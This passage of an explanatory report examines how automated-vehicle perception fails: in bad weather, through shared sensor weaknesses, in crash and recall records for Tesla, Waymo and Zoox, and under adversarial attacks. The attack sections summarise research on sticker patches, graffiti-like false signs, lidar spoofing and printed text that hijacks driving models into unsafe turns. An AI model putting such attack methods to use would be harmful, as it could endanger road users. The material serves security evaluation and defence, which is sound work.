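In all four cases, a car with a one-second reaction time would reach the sign before slowing much. But the ambulance caused most of the delay. Even on a clear day, it delayed recognition until 12 metres past the limit, and the bad weather added at most another 2.5 metres. These cases are therefore weak evidence of the effect of weather alone.

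On the rainy night, the average score rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 three metres later and then rose again. In a scenario from the second set, with extreme rain, fog, a low sun and a tree in front of the sign, the score passed 0.75 at 19.55 metres, then dropped well below that and stayed high only from about 8 metres. A test that recorded only whether the system ever recognised the sign would count both scenarios as successes.

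Vassilev and colleagues kept the dry-road limit for rainy scenarios, which favours the detectors, because by their own formula a car on wet asphalt could need about 51 metres to stop. But they tested detectors trained on general photographs, and ones trained on driving data might do better. Most of the evidence comes from simulation. A smaller set of drives with a real vehicle showed degradation consistent with the simulated results, but it doesn't provide failure rates for cars in service.

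### Injecting errors behind the sensors

Damaging the images shows whether the detector fails, but not always whether the failure would cause a crash. Nascimento and colleagues therefore bypassed the sensors and altered the list of objects that the perception system passes to the driving software. They simulated cars crossing a junction without traffic lights 18,356 times, 9,661 with such errors and 8,695 without.

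Five of the six types of error significantly raised the odds of a collision: missed objects, a blind region, an angular shift in objects' positions, delayed information, and phantom objects. The sixth, a linear shift in position, brought other vehicles significantly closer but did not produce a statistically significant rise in collisions.

Most of these errors resemble effects of the defects above. Dirt on a lens can create a blind region, a tilted lidar causes an angular shift, and a late clock makes the information out of date. Phantom objects probably make a collision more likely because a car that stops for one in the middle of a junction blocks crossing traffic.

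Fault injection of this kind measures what happens after a given error. It can't show how often a dirty lens causes that error, because the researchers choose the errors, so developers have to combine it with sensor tests and records from real use. The results also come from a single type of junction, and a linear shift might matter more when the car is following another closely.

### When two sensors fail together

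Many cars carry several kinds of sensor so that one can detect what another misses. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the car reacts if either of them detects the person. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or 1 pedestrian in a million.

A common-cause failure is one circumstance that makes supposedly independent components fail together. Engineers often allow for it with a factor β, the share of each component's failures that come from a shared cause. If p is the miss rate of each sensor, the probability that both miss is about

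βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, this is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 5 in 100,000. The shared 5% makes a joint miss about 50 times as likely as it would be if the sensors failed independently, and it causes nearly all joint misses. Reducing each sensor's miss rate tenfold reduces the joint rate only tenfold, rather than the hundredfold expected under independence. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness hardly helps.

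No single event has to disable both sensors for this to happen. It's enough that both find the same conditions difficult. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog, where each sensor misses 6% of pedestrians, and each misses 0.04% in clear air. Each sensor's average is still about 1 in 1,000. Even if the misses are otherwise unrelated, both sensors miss

0.01 × 0.06² + 0.99 × 0.0004² ≈ 0.000036

or 36 in a million. In a test of a million pedestrians in clear air, each sensor would miss about 400, and there would probably be no joint miss. The test would appear to confirm independence, much as in Butler and Finelli's example of flight software.

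Fog is a realistic choice because cameras and lidar both rely on light. In a uniform fog, contrast falls with distance d roughly as e^(−σd), where σ measures the fog's thickness. Lidar light travels out and back, so its echo weakens roughly as e^(−2σd), on top of the usual loss with distance. If visibility, usually defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, is 100 metres, then σ is about 0.03 per metre. At 50 metres, the camera keeps about 22% of the contrast and the lidar receives about 5% of the echo it would receive in clear air. Droplets close to the lidar can also reflect light and create false points.

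Heavy rain, snow, dust, smoke and spray from other vehicles can affect both the camera and the lidar. Dirt can cover both if they share a housing, and a knock can misalign both. Darkness harms the camera but not the lidar, which supplies its own light. Low sun mainly affects the camera, although it can add noise to a lidar pointed towards it.

Radar's much longer waves pass through fog far more easily, so it can detect objects in conditions where both other sensors fail. If a radar misses 1 pedestrian in 100 independently of the shared cause, adding it reduces joint misses from 5 in 100,000 to 5 in 10 million. But that independence also needs evidence, particularly if one network processes all three signals or the sensors share a clock or power supply.

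The calculations also depend on how the car combines the sensors. If it brakes only when the camera and lidar both detect a pedestrian, it has fewer false alarms but misses more pedestrians than it would with one sensor, about 2 in 1,000 if the sensors' misses are independent.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes in poor visibility involving cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but a driver has to supervise it. In one of the crashes, according to Fortune's *Fog dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024), a Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

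Tesla's FSD detects the road with cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver in time to take over. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes an alleged defect in which this system fails to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

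By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not recognise common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Supervising drivers act as a backup for the cameras, but they also see badly in fog and glare. Drivers who don't know that the cameras have failed have little reason to take over. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware of the problem or of their responsibility to intervene.

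Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of reading the camera sensor, "direct photon counting", eliminates the degradation from glare. This method might help with exposure, but it can't recover light that fog has blocked.

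On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of investigation. NHTSA estimates that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles and plans to examine six more recent incidents that may be related. The agency is also concerned that the updated system, like the original, may fail to detect degraded visibility or warn drivers appropriately.

In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of the evidence that an average performance figure leaves out. Tesla must state how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust its training and test data contain, and give the counts of true and false positives and negatives for its degradation detectors, with the thresholds used. It must also say how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver, and which conditions the software can't recognise. NHTSA also asks about a 2024 change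 that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, and requests the tests and messages behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

The nine crashes can't be converted into a failure rate without the mileage driven in fog or glare. NHTSA has requested Tesla's monthly mileage with and without FSD, but not the mileage in those conditions. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labels prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes involving FSD, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

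The letter also quotes a post in which Tesla cited its fleet's enormous mileage as evidence that FSD can safely handle "whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". That mileage would support the claim only if Tesla could find the rare conditions in its records and show what FSD did in them.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. In early December 2026 the investigation was apparently still open, with no recall publicly announced. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't recall the cars, a panel will consider whether the agency should force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

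## Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an input or object that someone designs to make a system err. For example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can try many printed patterns on a computer and put up only one that works. A failure rate measured on natural data doesn't apply to such inputs, because it depends on how often each kind of input occurs. The weather affects how often a raindrop on the lens hides a pedestrian, whereas an attacker decides when and where to use an adversarial input.

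### Average error and worst error

Let x be an image, y the correct answer for it and f(x) the detector's answer. The loss L is 1 if the detector is wrong and 0 if it is right. A is the set of changes δ that an attacker could make to the image, and E is the average over images in real use.

| Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|
| E[ L(f(x), y) ] | E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in A ] |
| Share of natural images on which the detector errs | Share of natural images that an attacker can turn into errors |

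Suppose there are ten million ways to put small stickers on a stop sign, and ten of them make a detector miss it. A tester who tries 30,000 at random has a 97% chance of seeing no miss. The tester can correctly claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 10,000 sticker patterns make the detector miss the sign. But an attacker needs only one of the ten. An attacker with a copy of the network can find one far faster than by random trials, because the calculations that developers use to reduce a network's errors can also be used to increase them.

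Once the pattern is on the sign, every passing car with the same software can make the same error, which is a common-cause failure across a whole fleet. The attacker can also pick the most dangerous junction, which changes the outer average in the worst-case expression to a maximum as well.

A detector's worst case depends on which attacks A includes. If A includes covering the lens with a cloth, every camera system fails. A claim that a system withstands attacks therefore means little unless it specifies which ones.

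### Altered pixels, printed patterns and false signals

In a digital attack, an attacker changes the pixel values of an image after the camera has taken it. The changes can be too small for a person to see, but the attacker needs access to the data inside the car. Printed patches and stickers don't require this access, but they have to work from many distances and angles and in different light.

An attacker can also aim signals at the sensors. *AD²* (2026) describes sound that disturbs a camera's image stabiliser and blurs the picture, and electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips to it. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), researchers sent false laser signals to the lidar of real vehicles and shifted the vehicles' estimates of their own position by more than 4.2 metres, more than a typical lane width. All three positioning programs they tested were vulnerable.

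False lidar signals can also hide an object from a car, although this does not necessarily cause a crash. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, a collision requires the car to rely on lidar more than on its other sensors and the attacker to keep a close, moving object hidden for long enough.

Using two cameras does not necessarily protect a perception system from being misled. Stereo cameras estimate distance by matching points between two images, and a repeated pattern creates several plausible matches. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), Sara Rampazzi and colleagues projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger braking. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026),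 scratches on one camera's cover shifted a commercial stereo camera's distance estimate even though the other cover was clean. Two methods for cleaning up the images left roughly 30% to 45% of the shift in daytime.

### Signs that cars misread

In the best-known physical attack, Evtimov and colleagues put stickers on a real stop sign in 2017, and an image classifier classified it as "Speed Limit 45" in a stationary laboratory test (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system in real driving.

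These results didn't show how many commercial systems were vulnerable. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested published attacks on four car models, in 30 combinations. Two combinations hid a stop sign in all three runs, and the other 28 failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

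A major reason seems to be that many commercial systems remember a sign. Once the software has recognised it, the sign stays on the display until the car has passed it. Someone who wants to hide a sign must therefore prevent recognition throughout the approach, while someone who wants a false sign to appear needs to succeed only once. If a car takes 50 images on its approach and errors are independent, an attack that hides the sign in 90% of images succeeds with probability

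0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

A false sign that fools the system in only 5% of images appears with probability

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Real errors come in runs, so the contrast would be smaller in practice.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because both successful combinations hid a sign, which is the harder task. Attacks also transfer poorly to networks they weren't designed for. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an older false stop sign that fooled its intended detector in 98.6% of simulated scenes but fooled most other detectors in fewer than 5%.

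The NDSS results come from a small number of runs. Three successes in three runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 37%. Three runs are also too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally, because an attack that succeeds on one approach in five has about an even chance of failing all three times.

Ma and colleagues had much more success with newly designed false signs. They made images that resemble graffiti or advertisements and drove two production cars from leading brands past them, ten times for each scenario, clearing the systems' memory between runs. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. When the researchers showed such images to people, only 21% thought they were looking at a real sign. The drives all took place on one sunny afternoon. An observer watched the display, so the results don't show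 that either car would have braked. In a simulation of a complete driving system, however, a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Older false signs never made it stop, mainly because the detector recognised them only at close range.

Some newer driving models read text in the scene, so attackers can try to manipulate them with printed signs. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a study in which a printed instruction made a driving model start a turn even though it still recognised the pedestrians in its way. Against a tracking system for drones, such signs succeeded 95.5% of the time. The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked* (2026) describes a model from the same study that would drive through an occupied crosswalk after reading a one-word sign. The researchers used simulations and a robotic vehicle rather than production cars, but a model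 like this could have perfect recall for pedestrians and still drive into one.

### Whether physical attacks matter for road safety

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects that vandals have easier methods than adversarial inputs, such as putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it over. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, so designers already need a way to handle a sign that the detector misses. The paper also questions whether a detector that resists tiny changes is worth having if it does worse on unaltered signs.

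In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed altered stop signs from earlier research, filmed them from a range of distances and measured how often four detectors found them. They then used these detection rates in a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The most effective attack succeeded against its detector 71% of the time, but no attack made the car run a stop sign in any of the ten trials at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour. The detectors still found the signs often enough while the car had room to stop. In one case, the car needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 miles an hour, and the detector found the altered sign in 90% of images taken from 15 to 20 metres away.

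The 71% average is misleading because it gives equal weight to nine distance bands between 4 and 45 metres, and beyond 20 metres that detector missed every sign, with or without stickers. For the unaltered sign, the same calculation gives a miss rate of 66%, so the stickers added only about five percentage points.

The earlier attacks failed partly because nobody had designed them to defeat a whole car, so their failure doesn't prove the critics right. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to take account of the car's braking distance and the rest of its software, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70 percentage points. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for tests on real hardware in which the car reacts to what it perceives. It cites patches on the road surface that made an automated steering system leave its lane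 within a driver's reaction time.

Later stages of the software can still stop an attack. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies cars that share perception data, where one malicious car can send false positions to the others. In one simulated run, a false vehicle that seemed to cut in made the receiving car brake to 18 km/h. In another, the false vehicle stayed far enough ahead that the planning software didn't treat it as a close obstacle, and the car kept its speed. Such attacks make unsafe outcomes more frequent but don't always cause them.

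The critics' objection is strong for hidden stop signs but weaker for false signs and false obstacles, which can cause sudden braking on a road where nobody has removed anything. People are also likely to replace a fallen stop sign, but they may leave a false sign in place for months if it looks like graffiti. These experiments measure what an attacker can achieve but don't estimate how often anyone will try.

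### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Filters for adversarial patterns can do more harm than good. Ma and colleagues tested one that reduced the success rate of their false signs to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of real signs. With another filter, the detector still found 97% of real signs, but the false signs succeeded 83% of the time.

Many defences have also failed against attacks that came later. A developer who tries known attacks and finds no error has learned only that those attacks didn't work. This led researchers to look for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a defined set can alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave such a guarantee for image classifiers of any size. Their method turns an existing classifier into a "smoothed" one:

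1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.
2. Run the original classifier on all the copies. Let pA be the probability of the most common label and pB the probability of the runner-up.
3. Give the most common label as the answer.

The size of a change to the image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its colour values. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change smaller than R can alter the smoothed answer, where

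R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values are about 2.33 and −2.33, so

R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58

The proof relies on overlap. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but if the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely coincide and the leading label can't lose many votes. In the worst case, a change of size 0.58 reduces its share from 99% to

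Φ(2.33 − 0.58/0.25) ≈ 50%

and only beyond that point could another label win.

A radius of 0.58 allows an attacker to change a single colour value by 148 of its 255 levels, or 1,000 values by about 5 levels each. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes all three colour values of each pixel by 100 levels has a size of about 34, nearly 60 times the radius. The certificate therefore doesn't cover ordinary stickers or larger changes to the scene, such as a low sun or a van that hides half a pedestrian. Researchers have extended smoothing to regions of other shapes, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), but somebody still has to describe the permitted changes mathematically.

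The certificate also guarantees only that small changes to the image won't change the label, so a classifier that labels a pedestrian as a post will keep doing so. The theorem covers one label for one image, whereas a car's braking depends on bounding boxes and tracks over many frames.

To account for wrong answers, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues obtained the following results on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories.

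| Radius r | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the same classifier without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but destroys detail that the classifier needs, so certifying larger changes costs ordinary accuracy.

Certified accuracy accounts for the worst case around each image but still averages over the images. A classifier could reach a certified accuracy of 99.8% without certifying any image of a person in low sun, if those images made up 0.2% of the test set. The ImageNet figures come from 500 test images, so the 49% has a margin of about four percentage points either way from sampling error alone.

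Each certificate also has its own statistical confidence. Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies, accepting a 0.1% chance of an incorrect certificate. As with failure-free tests, if all n copies receive the same label, the lower limit on pA is 0.001^(1/n). With 100,000 copies, the certified radius is therefore at most about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds to compute. A moving car could use the smoothed answer without computing a certificate, but on 2019 hardware that took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, too slow for ten frames a second.

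The 99.9% confidence concerns the random noise around one image, so it does not measure how often a car will brake correctly. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that expectations of "guaranteed" robustness may create security risks, and argue that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification methods.

### Where safety and security standards meet

ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, so a team could follow it fully and still have no evidence about the effect of a pattern that someone projects onto a car. The standard covers foreseeable misuse by drivers, but not deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. Evidence about attacks has to come from security work under ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE, 2021).

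Attacks have no stable natural frequency, so security engineers can't multiply the harm from an attack by how often it occurs. Instead, they list what an attacker might want to achieve and how they might do it, then rate the severity of the harm and the feasibility of each attack. One method in ISO/SAE 21434 rates feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment that the attack requires.

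These ratings can become outdated quickly. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) compares two simulated attacks on a car's internal signals during a lane change. An attacker with full knowledge of how the car responds caused a peak departure of 1.25 metres, and one without that knowledge caused 1.27 metres. Both attacks received a severity rating of S3. An assessor who had rated the danger as low because few people know the car's inner workings would have to revise that rating. Similarly, experts may need months to develop an attack on a detector, but others may need much less effort to copy it once it is published.

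Security work identifies the changes that a plausible attacker could make, which form the set A in the worst-case expression. The safety team can then test whether the detector would still let the car brake in time under those changes. Working together also helps the teams find conflicts between the two kinds of risk. For example, lowering the detector's score threshold makes it harder for an attacker to hide a pedestrian but easier to make the car stop for a false one.

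Neither standard explains in detail how to do this for a neural network. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* notes that the established safety and security standards for vehicles lack specific guidelines for AI-based systems. The safety team may leave out a sticker attack because it is deliberate, and security engineers who concentrate on networks and software updates may never consider it because the attacker doesn't touch the car's electronics.

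Some weaknesses belong in both the safety and the security analysis. Rampazzi notes that repeated patterns can disturb a stereo camera without any attacker, and a striped fence may be enough. The safety team treats the fence as a triggering condition and can estimate how often it occurs, while the security team considers how an attacker could exploit the same weakness at a chosen place and time. Rampazzi's team changed the distance calculation to detect repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, which can help in both cases.

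## What the records of robotaxi fleets show

A large fleet in ordinary traffic tests a perception system in ways that no collection of images can, because the cars must handle whatever they encounter. If good average performance over enough miles could show that a system handles rare critical events, Waymo's record, the largest public one, should show it.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

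| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The counts are derived from Waymo's published rates and reductions, with some rounding. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human figures are exact.

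Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires of companies with automated cars, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without that correction, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

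Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that its cars are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". The newest figures support this for serious injuries and injured pedestrians, where the human rates are about 19 and 13 times Waymo's, but not for injuries of any kind, where the human rate is between five and six times Waymo's. The figure of 19 rests on three crashes, and the true ratio could be as low as about 7.

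The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion from older data. It took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Results varied by city, with 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

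Part of the reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty, not from better perception. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that just over half of driverless crashes happened with nobody in the car. Among the crashes Jang compared, 66% of the human ones injured someone, against 28% of all the driverless ones and 44% of the driverless ones with a passenger on board. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap in injury rates. Waymo responds that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

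The reduction also depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected. In most serious rear-end crashes involving a driverless car, another vehicle runs into it. Jang found that driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, while human drivers did each equally often. Braking for false positives could contribute to such crashes, but Jang found no evidence that the cars' driving style caused them to be hit more often.

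Researchers at Hunter College argued in a report that Waymo had more fatal crashes and injuries per mile than New York's for-hire vehicles, but they later retracted the report's safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to Nessen (2026).

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on the same kinds of streets. That evidence doesn't cover freeways or snow, which is rare in the cities studied.

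The mileage is still too small to show that the cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes. At the national death rate in the RAND study, 271 million miles of human driving would result in about three deaths. Even with no deaths, the cars' record over that distance would fall just short of showing a lower rate at 95% confidence. With one death, showing this would take about 435 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it can't yet compare fatal crashes separately, and it counts them together with serious injuries.

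### A software fix for school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop arm from its side, because children may be about to cross. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and along its left side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week and considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

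Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a cause in the company's own software. The cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. This software sometimes treated a car that was stopping for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. The car had detected the bus, but according to the filing, a fault in prediction led to a wrong planning decision.

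Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 cars, on 10 December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions.

The Austin school district wanted Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked the company whether it would do so and mentioned 19 violations the district had documented. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin count had risen to 23, while Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025 (Education Week, 2026). If any of the Atlanta incidents happened before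 the August release, the new prediction method can't have caused them.

At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, and a fifth followed the Waymo. The assistant's answer was wrong, but the software had requested help identifying what was in front of the car, so perception may also have contributed.

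On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is a review of whether a remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had completed the software fix. The total number is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query will also examine what caused the later incidents. Until NHTSA or Waymo publishes an answer, outsiders cannot tell whether perception, prediction or planning was mainly at fault in those incidents.

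The fix didn't end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent. The defective software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix. The period afterwards was much longer, and the fleet was driving more. Suppose the cars committed 30 violations in 10,000 encounters with stopped school buses before the fix, and 40 in 40,000 afterwards. Most of the violations would have come after the fix, even though the rate had fallen from 0.3% to 0.1%.

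Waymo's reply is equally inconclusive. Cars can pass a bus illegally without a citation, as happened in the first incident Waymo linked to the defect. Schools are also closed for much of the summer, so the cars have had fewer encounters with school buses since March than one might assume.

### Closed freeways and smoke

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter closed freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving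 again and began to resume it on 25 June with new software.

The Phoenix events look like perception failures, because the cars didn't recognise the signs. According to the filing, the seven cars in the Bay Area wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so planning, perception or both may have been at fault.

Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. Since the cars share their software, the 13 events may amount to only two or three independent failures.

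Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its fleet of 105 cars in July 2026. On 20 June, one of them had driven without passengers into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Nobody was hurt. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". This suggests that perception was at least partly at fault, but the filing doesn't explain the root cause or specify whether the software failed to detect the smoke, failed to respond to it, or both.

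Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, but that is little reassurance unless we know how often its cars had encountered heavy smoke. Other companies' cars have also had trouble at emergency scenes. A week before the recall, the top US car-safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

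Two other recalls had clearer causes. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a rare perception failure in which a car about to move off could stop detecting a person lying right beside it. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the fault was in planning. A car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove into it.

These recalls are therefore only partly evidence about perception. But a crash rate combines the effects of every part of the system, so it can hide a rare failure in any of them.

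### Why the crash rate barely changes

In the sum from the first section, each condition adds f · q · h to the rate of harm, where f is the number of encounters per million miles, q is the chance of failure in each encounter, and h is the chance that a failure injures someone. If f or h is small, even a very high q has little effect on the sum.

Suppose that a car meets a stopped school bus with its signals on 50 times per million miles, and that 1 in 1,000 illegal passes injures a child. These figures are invented. If the car passed every one of those buses illegally, it would cause

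50 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.05

extra injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The reduction would go from 82% to 81%, a change well within the sampling error. A fleet that never stopped for a school bus would still appear far safer than human drivers.

In practice, the school-bus defect had even less effect on the figures, because an illegal pass without a collision is not counted as a crash. Austin and Atlanta, where schools recorded the violations, had no serious-injury crashes in Waymo's data, and Austin had the lowest injury crash rate of the five areas. The construction-zone failures could not affect the comparison, because Waymo leaves freeways out of it.

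More driving before August 2025 wouldn't have revealed the defect Waymo described either, because the company didn't release the software that caused it until that month. Its cars had already passed 100 million miles in July. Waymo's crash comparison pools miles from all its software versions, which makes the average more precise but gives little information about the newest version.

### What a rate per encounter would need

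To estimate q directly, someone has to divide the number of violations by the number of times the cars encountered a school bus. If a news report gave only a total of 20 violations, readers couldn't tell whether the cars had failed in 10% of 200 encounters or 0.1% of 20,000.

An encounter would be any occasion on which a car came upon a stopped school bus with its signals on and was legally required to stop. Encounters can't be counted from the car's software logs alone, because if the software mistakes a school bus for a lorry, the log will contain neither an encounter nor a violation, and the failure will be left out of the calculation. It would be better to compare the times and places at which buses extended their stop arms with the recorded positions of the cars. Cameras on the buses could then be used to count the violations, including those that never led to a citation.

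The encounters would also have to involve the current software. By the rule of three, a claim that the cars fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters needs 3,000 independent encounters without a violation. At the invented frequency of 50 encounters per million miles, that would take 60 million miles, or 30 weeks at the rate the fleet was driving in October 2025. If the software had an important update during that time, it would be unclear how much of the earlier evidence still counted. Even then, the result would be an average over all stopped buses, and the cars might do worse when they approach from a side street, as in Atlanta.

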